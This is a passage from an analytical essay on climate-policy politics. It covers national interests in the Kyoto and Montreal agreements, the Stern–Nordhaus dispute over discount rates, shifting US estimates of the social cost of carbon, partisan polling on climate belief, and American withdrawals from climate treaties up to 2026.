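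Rowlands correctly predicted 11 of the 24 responses. If all three possible responses were equally likely, random guessing would get 8 right on average, and would get at least 11 right about one time in seven. Rowlands cautiously concluded that the scheme may be helpful, but even that seems more favorable than these results justify.

For a 1997 study, Yasuko Kawashima interviewed experts from five rich countries. She classed the Netherlands and Germany as leaders, Britain and Japan as followers and the United States as a laggard. Interviewees from every country except the United States expressed concern about the effects of climate change, while the Americans stressed the cost of cutting emissions. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme would predict this. But Kawashima also found that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for cuts regardless of the evidence on damage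 or cost, and that pressure from the rest of the European Union had influenced Britain.

Estimates of damage for the five largest emitters suggest why two variables are not enough. Orszag and Dinan give the following figures for warming of 2.5°C, the European one being for the continent's OECD members:

| | Expected damage, as a share of GDP | Commitment under Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| India | 4.93% | No obligation to cut |
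| European Union | 2.83% | 8% cut |
| United States | 0.45% | 7% cut, but did not ratify |
| China | 0.22% | No obligation to cut |
| Russia | 0.65% gain | Emissions no higher than in 1990 |

The European Union, the United States and China took roughly the positions that their expected damage and costs would predict. India had the most to lose but accepted no limit on its emissions. Its income per head was $820, against $44,970 in the United States, so it could make a strong case that others should pay. India would probably count as an intermediate in the scheme, but that does not explain why it refused any binding cut.

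Russia ratified Kyoto, although its expected gains from warming and heavy dependence on fossil fuels make it look like a dragger. Sunstein explains that economic troubles had reduced Russian emissions to about 70% of their 1990 level by 1997, so Russia could meet its target of 100% without any cuts and have permits to sell. Germany and Britain also accepted targets that earlier changes at home had made much easier to meet. A state's position therefore depends on what it would have to do under a particular treaty, as well as on its vulnerability and the general cost of cutting emissions.

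### When an interest is also a belief

Australians were as vulnerable to ultraviolet light in 1970 as in 1987, but in 1970 no government wanted to restrict CFCs, because nobody had yet suggested that these chemicals destroyed ozone. Vulnerability can influence policy only when officials know about it, and they learned about this danger from scientists. Interests and scientific knowledge therefore should not be treated as separate explanations for the Montreal Protocol.

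Sprinz and Vaahtoranta largely accept this point. In 2002 they wrote that decision-makers can be moved by the "scientifically informed perception of an ecological risk", which may change even when the environment does not. They cite West Germany's policy on acid rain, which changed in the early 1980s when Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered. The country recognized a new interest without needing any change in its geography or industry.

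They deliberately classified states for the ozone talks using what decision-makers knew in the early 1980s. It became clear that ozone was thinning most towards the poles only after governments had agreed the Montreal Protocol. A researcher who used the later findings might have rated some northern countries as more vulnerable and so predicted different positions for them.

Judgments about the cost of cutting emissions also depend on beliefs. An early Clinton administration study estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to the average family's energy bill. An industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein considers the industry figure wildly inflated, but it received a lot of publicity. A senator who believed it would have judged the national interest very differently from one who believed the government's figure.

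The scheme is still useful. Differences in exposure and cost help explain why governments that read the same scientific findings took different positions, and the findings can help explain why positions changed over time.

Better science does not necessarily bring states closer together. A general warning that the climate is changing gives every government some reason to worry. A detailed forecast that warming will cost India almost 5% of its income and leave Russia slightly better off gives the two governments opposing incentives. If both believed the forecast, they would agree about the science but have less in common in negotiations than before.

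## Why agreed climate physics produced different estimates of damage

The best-known dispute over how to value climate damage began in October 2006, when the British government published a review by Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank. His most prominent critic was William Nordhaus of Yale, who pioneered models linking the economy and the climate. Both men took their climate physics from research the IPCC had assessed.

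Stern wanted to hold greenhouse gases at or below the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, when the level was already about 430. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, calculated that this would require emissions cuts of about 3% a year, starting almost immediately. Stern put the cost at around 1% of world GDP. Resilience's *Stern report* summarises his estimates that a tonne of carbon dioxide did at least $85 of damage, while emissions could be cut for less than $25 a tonne. The $85 estimate applied if the world carried on as before, and the figure would be nearer $30 if the world followed Stern's advice.

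Nordhaus recommended what he called a policy ramp, with modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. In his 2008 book *A Question of Balance*, he estimated that the best carbon tax was about $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2005, rising to roughly $55 by 2100. With that tax, emissions in 2050 would be about 25% lower than without a policy, and the planet would warm by about 2.6°C by the end of the century.

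### The Ramsey rule

Most of the gap comes from the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses count for less than present ones. Economists usually derive it from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

- **r** is the discount rate on consumption, meaning the goods and services people enjoy.
- **δ** is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less a person's welfare counts each year merely because it comes later.
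- **g** is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
- **η** measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

The formula therefore discounts future losses for two reasons. People are impatient, and our descendants will probably be richer than we are, so losing a dollar will matter less to them.

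| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| g | 1.3% | 2% |
| r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years | $249,000 | $4,700 |

Nordhaus's 5.5% is roughly an average for the first half-century, because growth slows over time in his model. The last row shows $1 million divided by (1 + r)¹⁰⁰. The same damage is worth more than fifty times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's.

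Much of the argument was about δ, but Anthoff, Tol and Yohe (2009) pointed out in *Discounting for Climate Change* that the other two terms matter too, and the table supports this. Adopting only Stern's δ would have lowered Nordhaus's rate to 4.1% and raised the present value of the damage to about $18,000. Adopting only Stern's η would have lowered the rate to 3.5% and raised the present value to about $32,000.

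In his 2007 review of Stern's report, Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own model, DICE, and left its assumptions about climate and damages unchanged. The optimal carbon tax for 2015 rose about tenfold, from $35 to $360 per tonne of carbon. Weitzman showed the same sensitivity to discounting with a simpler calculation, in which the world gives up 1% of its income now to avoid losing 5% of it a century from now. Each dollar spent returns $4.50 in present value under Stern's assumptions, but about ten cents under assumptions that Weitzman thought most economists would accept, which give a discount rate of 6%.

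In the rule p × D > c, the choice of discount rate therefore changes D even when nobody disputes p.

### Market behaviour or ethics

Nordhaus and others who take the discount rate from markets make a good argument that preventing damage should be compared with investing the same money. At 5.5%, $4,700 invested today would grow to $1 million in a century. If preventing $1 million of damage a century from now costs more than $4,700 today, people could invest the money instead, compensate the victims in full and have some left over. The weakness is that somebody has to keep the fund going for a hundred years and then pay the victims, and no government has set up such a fund.

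Weitzman added that economists should not pass off their own values as everyone's. People do not save as if they were using Stern's numbers. In a simple model, a family with δ near zero and η of 1 would save almost all its income, which is absurd. Stern replied that the result depends heavily on leaving out technical progress. With progress of 3% a year, δ of zero and η of 2, the best saving rate would be between 19% and 29%. This weakens the objection, but it relies on a higher η than Stern had used.

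Stern argued on ethical grounds that people's welfare should count equally no matter when they are born. If future welfare is discounted at Nordhaus's rate (δ) of 1.5% a year, someone born in 2006 counts for half as much as someone born in 1960. Stern set δ at 0.1% instead of zero only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive, and even that rate implies a risk of almost 10% per century. Future generations also take no part in today's markets, so interest rates cannot reflect their preferences.

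There is also no single market rate. After inflation, safe government bonds had returned about 1.5% over long periods and shares 6% or 7%. Anyone who wants to use a market rate must first decide whether cutting emissions is more like buying a bond or buying shares. Weitzman thought the higher rate suited losses that grow with the economy, while the lower rate made more sense for harms that depend less on how well the economy is doing, such as drowned coasts and damaged ecosystems.

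Stern seems to have the better case on pure time preference, since it is hard to find a moral reason for counting people less because they were born later. But that does not settle the discount rate r, because an economist who accepts a δ of zero can still choose a high η. Weitzman noted that a δ of 0, an η of 3 and growth of 2% also give an r of 6%.

Uncertainty about the rate favours Stern more than a simple average of the two rates would. If each man's rate is equally likely to be right, the expected value of the $1 million is about $127,000. That corresponds to a single rate of about 2.1%, compared with an average of 3.45%. Nearly all of the expected value comes from the low rate, because over a century the high rate reduces the $1 million to almost nothing. This argument, from Weitzman, works well if people are unsure what interest rates will be. It is less convincing for a moral disagreement,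 where there may be no fact about which side is right.

### Catastrophic tails

Weitzman thought both sides were focusing on the wrong part of the range of possible warming. Using the IPCC's figures, he put the chance that the world would be more than 6°C warmer in a century at about 3%, and argued that this small chance could matter more than all the outcomes in the middle of the range.

Weitzman's argument depends on how fast probabilities shrink as outcomes get worse. One more unit of consumption is worth an enormous amount to people close to ruin, but this matters little if terrible outcomes become unlikely quickly enough. Nobody has seen 6°C of warming, so economists have to estimate the odds from limited experience, and this uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be under a bell curve. The probabilities then fall more slowly than the value of extra consumption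 rises. In his model, the expected value of an extra unit of secure future consumption becomes infinite, whatever the discount rate.

Nordhaus objected that the infinity comes from assuming that losses have no limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, that assumption would oblige society to spend almost everything it has to reduce any tiny risk of extinction, including the risk from asteroids. The criticism of the mathematics is fair, but one can drop the infinity and still think the worst cases deserve most of the attention.

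Weitzman suggested that governments tighten emissions limits gradually while paying for research into early warning signs, and keep open the option of much faster cuts in ten or twenty years. He did not conclude that Stern's programme was right. He suspected that Stern had picked low values of δ and η because Stern was worried about disaster and his model had no better way to represent that concern.

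### Damage before anyone discounts it

The models also differ over the damage itself. Most used a damage function of the form

share of income lost = k × T^γ

where T is warming in degrees and γ is usually 2. Modellers choose k so that the loss at about 2.5°C comes out somewhere between 0% and 5%. Suppose it is 2%. With γ = 2, warming of 5°C then costs 8% of income, and with γ = 3 it costs 16%. There is no experience of a world 5°C warmer to choose between them. Weitzman remarks that economists settled on the formula largely because it was simple and easy to adjust.

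Stern's base case put the loss a century from now at about 5%, while other estimates were commonly 0% to 3%. Tol and Yohe (2006) accused him of counting risk twice and of assuming that people would stay as vulnerable as today for more than two centuries. The second criticism is serious, because richer societies can afford sea walls and air conditioning. Tol and Yohe accepted that his low discount rate was at least debatable.

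Damage estimates also depend on the weight given to losses in poor countries. At the incomes per head given earlier for India and the United States, a dollar lost by the average Indian counts about 55 times as much as one lost by the average American if η is 1, and about 3,000 times as much if η is 2. Stern estimated that giving poor regions more weight would raise his broadest measure of the damage from about 14% of world consumption to about 20%. DICE adds up the world's losses in dollars, without such weights.

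Neither side applied η quite consistently. Weitzman complained that Stern wanted a high η when comparing rich and poor countries but a low one when comparing the present with a richer future. An economist who discounts the future with an η of 2 but counts an Indian's dollar the same as an American's has the reverse inconsistency.

Finally, a government must decide whether to count harm to foreigners. The D in the rule p × D > c excludes that harm, which leads to free-riding. Counting worldwide damage makes sense for a government that cares about foreigners or expects other countries to do the same in return.

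### One government, several answers

American officials have had to make all these choices in public, because federal agencies use the social cost of carbon when they assess new rules. This is the estimated harm, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Administration | Official figure per tonne | Harm counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | $21 | Worldwide | 3% |
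| Obama, by 2016 | $42 | Worldwide | 3% |
| First Trump, from 2017 | About $1 to $7 | United States only | 7% and 3% |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | Worldwide | 3% |
| Biden, 2023 | $190 | Worldwide | 2% |
| Second Trump, 2025 | None, unless the law requires one | United States only | 3% and 7% |

(The first row is for emissions in 2010 and the others with figures are for 2020. The $42 and the $51 are the same estimate before and after adjusting for inflation.)

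Under Obama, the US estimate of the social cost of carbon rose mainly because academics had updated the three models used to calculate it. The first Trump administration kept those models but stopped counting damage abroad, which cut the estimate to about $7, or about $1 at a 7% discount rate. Biden's officials then restored the earlier method, and neither change was prompted by a discovery about the atmosphere.

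The EPA's estimate rose to $190 because the agency adopted newer models of the climate, damages and future growth, and also lowered the discount rate. A 2022 study led by Kevin Rennert, whose model was one of the EPA's sources, estimated $80 with a 3% rate and $185 with a 2% rate. The newer models therefore probably account for about $30 of the increase, and the lower rate for most of the rest.

The EPA arrived at 2% by following the method in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, in which Newell, Pizer and Prest set δ and η to match interest rates and uncertainty about economic growth. Interest rates had fallen a long way since the 1990s, so this market-based method gave a number quite close to Stern's without relying on his ethics.

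In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that produced the estimates, and in May the White House told agencies to leave the social cost of carbon out of their decisions unless a law plainly required it. Some states still use the idea. *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026) reports that Virginia's governor referred to the social cost of carbon in her new energy plan in October 2026.

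### Whether the valuations have converged

Economists now agree more about discounting than in 2006. In a survey Weitzman published in 2001, more than 2,000 economists gave rates that averaged about 4% and varied widely. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 specialists for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median rate was 2%, more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and over 90% would accept a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. The two surveys asked different groups, so the drop in rates may overstate how many people changed their minds. But the range most specialists now accept includes Stern's 1.4% and is well below 5.5%.

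The British Treasury moved more slowly, lowering its headline discount rate for public projects from 3.5% to 3% only in 2026, after what the University of York (2026) called landmark research. The British government had commissioned Stern's review, but for two decades it assessed ordinary projects such as roads and hospitals at a much higher rate than his.

Nordhaus also revised his position. In the 2023 version of DICE, which he built with Lint Barrage, the best carbon price for 2020 was about $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with the $7 he had recommended for 2005. Inflation and the later date explain only part of the increase. Stern (2026) still maintains, in *The lessons of my 2006 landmark climate review matter more than ever*, that the case for action was strong in 2006 and is stronger now.

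Estimates of physical and economic damage have spread further apart. Many newer studies use past weather to estimate how heat affects growth instead of fitting a curve to the level of income. This can make a large difference because growth effects build up. Losing a third of a percentage point of growth each year for fifty years would leave incomes about 15% lower than they would otherwise have been.

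In 2024 Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that each degree of warming eventually lowers world GDP by 12%, which implied a social cost of carbon of more than $1,000. They later raised their estimate of the loss to over 20%. They also concluded that large countries such as the United States would gain from cutting emissions even if they acted alone. If that is right, climate change looks much more like the ozone problem than the Kyoto figures suggested. But their method compares years that were unusually warm or cool for the whole planet, and there have been few such years.

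Another 2024 study, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz in *Nature*, estimated that past emissions had already committed the world to losing 19% of its income by about 2050. Central banks used the work in their risk scenarios. Other researchers then found that the economic data from Uzbekistan were faulty, and that leaving out that one country reduced the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data, changed their method and got 17% for mid-century, with a wider range of uncertainty. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction.

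The mid-century result barely changed, but this offers little reassurance because the revised analysis used a different method as well as different data. An estimate of global losses that depends so much on one country's accounts is not solid enough to bring governments to agreement.

Research from 2026 raises the estimated damage but does not settle its size. Nordqvist (2026), in *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon*, reports that a study in *Nature Climate Change* valued the work lost to heat at $41 per tonne of carbon dioxide. That is close to the $51 that Biden's officials first used for all damage combined, but the 90% interval runs from $1 to $108. In a working paper from November, *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner find that allowing for differences between the seasons takes a further 0.052 percentage points off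 yearly growth by mid-century, making the damage about 16% larger than in a simpler model.

In 2024, Frances Moore and colleagues combined the published estimates with a survey of experts and found an average of $283 per tonne. The average has clearly risen since 2006, but the range has not narrowed much, and official American policy has moved in the opposite direction.

### Whether valuations drive policy

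Valuations of climate damage have had some direct influence on policy. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected American fuel-economy standards because officials had assigned no value to the benefit of lower emissions, and agencies afterwards needed an estimate of that value. A higher estimate makes a strict rule easier to defend. A New York Times obituary, quoted in MIT News' *William Nordhaus Dies; Nobel Winner Influenced Climate Policy*, credits Nordhaus with influencing policy under several presidents.

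But such calculations have less influence on the largest decisions. In *What economists just don’t get about climate change*, Kaufman (2026) writes that economists in his field "are used to being ignored". Biden's main climate law sidelined the carbon price that most of them recommend, and Trump's second administration gutted federal climate policy. Kaufman partly blames economists, who look for the cheapest next tonne of emissions to cut, while campaigners want to change the whole energy system.

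The order of events in Washington also suggests that policy often comes before the estimate. Each new president had announced a direction on climate before officials revised the figure, and each revision fitted that direction. There were respectable arguments for a 2% discount rate and for counting foreign harm, so the order alone does not make the figures dishonest. But a change in the official figure is poor evidence that a government has changed its belief about the risk.

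In 2009 Britain openly switched from valuing carbon by the damage it does to valuing it by the cost of meeting national emissions targets. After Parliament adopted a stricter target in 2019, officials raised the value of a tonne emitted in 2020 from about £70 to about £240.

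## How party politics divided belief in the United States and led to treaty withdrawals

The official American estimate of climate damage rose and fell with the party in the White House. Republican and Democratic voters had meanwhile come to disagree about the more basic question of whether people are warming the planet at all. This division is newer than the science. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 in which Gallup asked Americans how much they worried about global warming and five other environmental problems. In 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report, Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers. On a scale of worry from 0 to 18, a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat who were otherwise alike differed by about 1 point in 1990, 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 points in 2010.

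### What the polls found

Since 2001, Gallup has asked people whether global warming is caused by "the effects of pollution from human activities" or by natural changes in the environment. *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* (Branch, 2026) reproduces this wording. The table gives the share in each party who chose human activities, next to the IPCC's latest wording on human influence. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and those for 2026 come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

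| Poll (March) | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points | IPCC's latest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 53% | 70% | 17 | Likely |
| 2006 | 44% | 69% | 25 | Likely |
| 2007 | 46% | 75% | 29 | Very likely |
| 2010 | 31% | 68% | 37 | Very likely |
| 2013 | 35% | 77% | 42 | Very likely |
| 2014 | 36% | 77% | 41 | Extremely likely |
| 2016 | 43% | 84% | 41 | Extremely likely |
| 2026 | 28% | 90% | 62 | Unequivocal |

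No IPCC report visibly narrowed the gap between the parties. The gap grew by four points after the fourth assessment's report on physical science, which came out a month before the 2007 poll. It shrank by one point after the fifth assessment's, which came out between the 2013 and 2014 polls. Changes this small mean little, because Gallup interviews only about 1,000 people, perhaps 300 from each party, so sampling error alone could move the gap by eight points. But the overall growth from 17 points to 62 is far too large to be sampling error.

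*Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (Dunlap, 2008) reports that 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Gallup in 1997 that the effects of global warming had already begun. In 2026, 28% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats gave Gallup that answer.

From 2001 to 2008, the share of Republicans who blamed human activity for global warming fell from 53% to 40%. Over the same years, about 55% of Republicans said most scientists believed that global warming was occurring, so the decline did not simply reflect ignorance of scientists' views.

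The gap between Democrats and Republicans ranges from 62 points to 32, depending on how the question is worded. Pew, another polling organisation, asks whether the Earth is warming "mostly because of human activity such as burning fossil fuels", mostly because of natural patterns, or whether there is no solid evidence of warming. In March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans chose human activity, a gap of 54 points (NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026)). NCSE's *Are younger Republicans warming up to climate change?* reports a 2025 poll that also let people choose human and natural causes equally. In that poll, 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans attributed warming entirely or mostly to humans, a gap of 32 points.

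According to Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), the gap between the parties has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016, a period that includes the IPCC's sixth assessment. National opinion has hardly changed in that time, with between 45% and 53% of Americans blaming human activity. Among Republicans, about four in ten of those under 30 accept that people are the main cause, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. The gap between the parties may therefore narrow eventually, unless young Republicans adopt their party's usual view as they get older.

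### Cues from party leaders

Few people read scientific assessments, so most rely on someone else's account of them. If Democrats and Republicans each listen to their own party's politicians, their beliefs will diverge when the two parties' politicians disagree.

The best evidence comes from the autumn of 1997, when President Clinton and Vice President Gore campaigned for action on global warming ahead of the Kyoto conference and many leading Republicans voiced doubts. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, published in Resources, describes surveys by the psychologist Jon Krosnick and two colleagues of 688 adults before the campaign and a new sample of 725 after it. Overall opinion barely changed, but the share of strong Democrats who said the world had been warming rose from 72% to 86%, while the share of strong Republicans went from 68% to 69%. On future warming, the change was among strong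 Republicans, and the share who expected it fell from 67% to 55%.

Most of the change came from people who knew little about the subject. The gap between strong partisans in beliefs about past warming grew from 1 point to 20 among people who said they knew little or nothing about global warming, and from 9 points to 11 among those who said they knew more. New science is an unlikely explanation, because the IPCC published no major assessment between the two surveys. The exact figures are uncertain, since strong partisans with little knowledge must have been a small part of each sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if people without settled views followed leaders they trusted.

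The sociologists Brulle and Jenkins found that partisan statements explained the rise and fall of public worry about climate change better than any other factor.

Activists and primary voters can also push candidates towards their own views, and voters do not follow every leader on every subject. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, supported limits on greenhouse gases, yet the share of Republicans who blamed warming on human activity fell from 40% that year to 31% in 2010. Radio hosts may have influenced Republicans more than McCain did. According to Gallup, conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh had been attacking the evidence for warming and the proposals to limit emissions since the 1990s.

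### Why education did not help

Better-educated Republicans are no more likely than other Republicans to agree with scientists that people are causing global warming, which suggests that their doubt does not come from ignorance. Pew found in 2026 that about one in five Republicans blamed human activity, whatever their level of education. Among Democrats, the figure rose from 63% of those who had not gone beyond high school to 90% of those with a postgraduate degree. Republicans who felt well informed were less likely to agree with scientists. In Gallup's polls from 2010 to 2016, 42% of Republicans who said they did not understand global warming very well thought people were causing it, compared with 20% of those who said they did.

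Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, offered an influential explanation for this division. In a 2012 study in *Nature Climate Change*, he and his colleagues tested 1,540 American adults on their scientific knowledge and skill with numbers. People with egalitarian values disagreed with people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom about the danger of climate change, and the disagreement was greatest among the highest scorers. Kahan argued that this is rational for each person, because one voter's opinion has no effect on the climate, but an opinion that the voter's group rejects can lose them friends and standing. In his account, people who are good at reasoning use that skill to defend what their group believes.

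Critics accept the pattern but doubt that it shows people protecting an identity. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) and Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) argued that people who start with different beliefs and trust different sources may reach different conclusions even when they are trying to be accurate.

A small calculation shows how the same report can widen a disagreement. Suppose one reader puts the probability of serious danger at 0.7 and thinks an alarming IPCC report is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Another puts the probability at 0.3 and suspects that the scientists would write much the same thing either way, so this reader thinks the report is only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real. Under Bayes' rule, the first reader multiplies their odds by 5 and the second by 1.2, which raises their probabilities to 0.92 and 0.34. Both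 have moved towards the scientists, but the difference between them has grown from 0.40 to 0.58.

The critics are right that Kahan's survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. But under either one, another report from the same scientists is unlikely to lead the two readers to agree.

Krosnick's study seems to conflict with this evidence, since it found that the least informed people divided most. Guber notes that later studies found the opposite. Timing may explain the difference. In 1997 the parties were only starting to take sides, so the views of people with no firm opinion could shift most. By 2010 anyone who followed the subject closely knew their party's position.

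### Organised doubt

Fossil fuel companies, business associations and conservative think tanks spent years disputing the science in public. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in *Science* in 2023 that, from the late 1970s onwards, scientists at the oil company Exxon forecast global warming accurately while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. Politicians took up the same argument. In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue".

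It is much harder to show how many minds the campaign changed. Dunlap and his colleagues, who give it a large role, cite one experiment in which a message denying climate change lowered people's belief in it, but messages about economic opportunity or national security had no effect. This is some evidence that doubt is easier to spread than to remove, though one message in a survey is very different from decades of broadcasts and advertisements.

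CFC manufacturers also paid for a campaign against the science, but it did not split the parties. Industry money was therefore probably not enough to divide them without some other condition, such as an audience that already disliked the policies the findings seemed to require.

### Dislike of the remedies

In a 2014 study, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay showed people the same scientific statement about future warming, along with one of two proposed solutions. Among Republicans, 22% agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement indicated when the solution was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation. Democrats gave similar answers whichever solution they saw.

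The idea that dislike of regulation makes people doubt the science fits the timing, because the parties separated around the Kyoto negotiations, when global warming first seemed likely to bring large costs. It fits recent polling less well. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from Yale and George Mason University, reports that 56% of conservative Republican voters surveyed in April 2026 supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. A month earlier, Pew had found that only 14% of conservative Republicans thought people were the main cause of warming. The word "pollutant" may account for some of the support, but many people still seem to reject the science while accepting a rule that follows from it, which is hard to explain by a dislike of regulation.

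### Telling people that scientists agree

Many campaigners hoped to overcome partisan division by telling people that about 97% of climate scientists agree humans are warming the planet. In theory, people who learn this will revise their own belief, then worry more, and finally support action.

In experiments, telling people about a scientific consensus changes their estimate of scientific agreement more than their own beliefs. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food in a 2022 analysis. Hearing about the consensus raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. In a 2024 study of more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 on estimates of the consensus and between 0.06 and 0.10 on beliefs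 about climate change. The message had no direct effect on support for public action.

An effect of 0.12 would raise the share of people who accept a claim by about four or five percentage points. The message is cheap and may be worth using, but it would close less than a tenth of the gap in the Gallup poll even if every Republican heard it, no Democrat did and the effect never wore off.

### Why ozone did not divide the parties

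The Senate voted 80–2 in 1987 to ask President Reagan to seek the virtual elimination of ozone-depleting chemicals, and in March 1988 it approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously. Reagan called the protocol "an important milestone". His administration had been divided over the treaty, but the disagreement was among Republicans.

Sunstein emphasises that skin cancer is easy to picture. The treaty also appeared to offer the United States large benefits at low cost, and the largest CFC producer supported international controls. Republican politicians therefore had little reason to attack the science, and Republican voters received no signal to do so.

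The timing probably mattered too. In 1990 Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in their worry about any of the environmental problems that Guber examined, including ozone. They later divided over ozone as well. Gallup (2006) found that 50% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans worried a great deal about damage to the ozone layer, a gap nearly as wide as the one on global warming (49% and 16%). By then the treaty was nearly twenty years old, and some people may have stopped worrying because it was working, but that would not explain why Republicans worried so much less than Democrats.

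A later vote suggests that cost and industry's position still matter a great deal. In 2022 the Senate voted 69–27, with 21 Republicans in favor, to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that cuts HFCs, the chlorine-free substitutes for CFCs, because they are powerful greenhouse gases. American manufacturers wanted the amendment because they had already developed replacements. It was in effect a climate measure, and it passed when the parties were about as far apart on climate science as they had ever been.

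### From Kyoto to the second exit from Paris

American governments mostly gave reasons other than doubt about the science when they rejected or left climate agreements:

| Decision | Main reasons given |
|---|---|
| 1997: Senate votes 95–0 against a treaty like Kyoto | Cost, and no limits for developing countries |
| 2001: George W. Bush rejects Kyoto | Cost, unfairness and ineffectiveness |
| 2017: Donald Trump announces first exit from Paris | Cost, unfairness and little effect on temperature |
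| 2025: Trump orders second exit from Paris | Cost and unfair burdens |
| 2026: Trump orders exit from the climate convention and the IPCC | Sovereignty, economic strength and waste |

The Senate vote came in July 1997, before the autumn campaign that Krosnick studied, and no Democrat voted against the resolution. The party split therefore cannot explain why the United States first turned away from Kyoto. Cost and the exemption for China and India are better explanations.

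Bush cited the vote in March 2001, when he wrote to four senators that Kyoto would "cause serious harm to the U.S. economy" and was "an unfair and ineffective means" of dealing with climate change. He also mentioned incomplete scientific knowledge, but as a reason not to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants. The White House then asked the National Academy of Sciences about the science, and the Academy reported in June that human activities were adding greenhouse gases to the air and causing temperatures to rise. Bush quoted the report in a speech a few days later and still called Kyoto "fatally flawed". His administration publicly accepted the assessment's main finding but kept the same policy. In the rule p × D > c, its objection was about the cost, c, so a firmer estimate of the probability, p, did not change its decision.

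When Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, he likewise spoke mainly about lost jobs and about the agreement letting China increase its emissions. He added that the agreement would lower temperatures by only 0.2°C by 2100, an argument that depends on the premise that emissions cause warming.

The US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden reversed it within months. Leaving and rejoining were easy because Barack Obama had joined without asking the Senate for the two-thirds majority that a treaty requires, which he almost certainly could not have got. When the parties disagree this much, a president can either join an agreement that the next president can leave or stay out.

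Trump ordered the second exit from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office. His order said that environmental agreements must not "unduly or unfairly burden the United States". The exit took effect on 27 January 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). A UN report links the abandoned American pledge to higher projected warming (Harlan, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, 2026).

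Three weeks before that exit took effect, Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, including the UN climate convention and the IPCC. In a fact sheet quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the White House accused many of them of promoting "radical climate policies" that conflict with American sovereignty and economic strength.

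President Trump has gone further than the official reasons, calling global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world" (Gelles and Friedman, 2026, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*). Doubt about the science and dislike of the cost would each lead a government to leave Paris, so that decision cannot show which mattered more. Leaving the IPCC reveals more about motive, because the panel requires no emissions cuts and depends on voluntary payments, so membership cost the United States very little. A government that leaves such a body either distrusts its findings or does not want to lend them its authority.

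### The 2025 science report

The administration also commissioned its own scientific assessment, which the Department of Energy published in July 2025. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose the five researchers who wrote it, all of whom were known for questioning mainstream views on climate change. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the warming seemed less damaging to the economy than commonly believed and that aggressive emissions cuts might do more harm than good. Most of their case was therefore about D, the damage.

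On the same day, the EPA proposed to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" was the basis for federal limits on those gases. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine responded in September with a self-funded review. They concluded that the finding had been accurate, that the evidence for it had grown stronger, and that the harm was "beyond scientific dispute". More than 85 scientists also published a rebuttal of the department's report, which they said misrepresented research.

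The department had five like-minded authors write its report in a few months, whereas the Academies used a larger committee and outside reviewers, so the Academies' conclusion deserves much more weight. The EPA still overturned the endangerment finding in February 2026, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* (2026) notes. In 2001 the White House had accepted the Academy's science but objected to the cost of acting on it. By 2025 the government had found its own experts to dispute how serious the harm was.

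American voters are less hostile to climate research than this suggests. In an April 2026 survey by Yale and George Mason University, 77% of registered voters opposed ordering federal agencies to stop studying global warming.

### The prospects for a return

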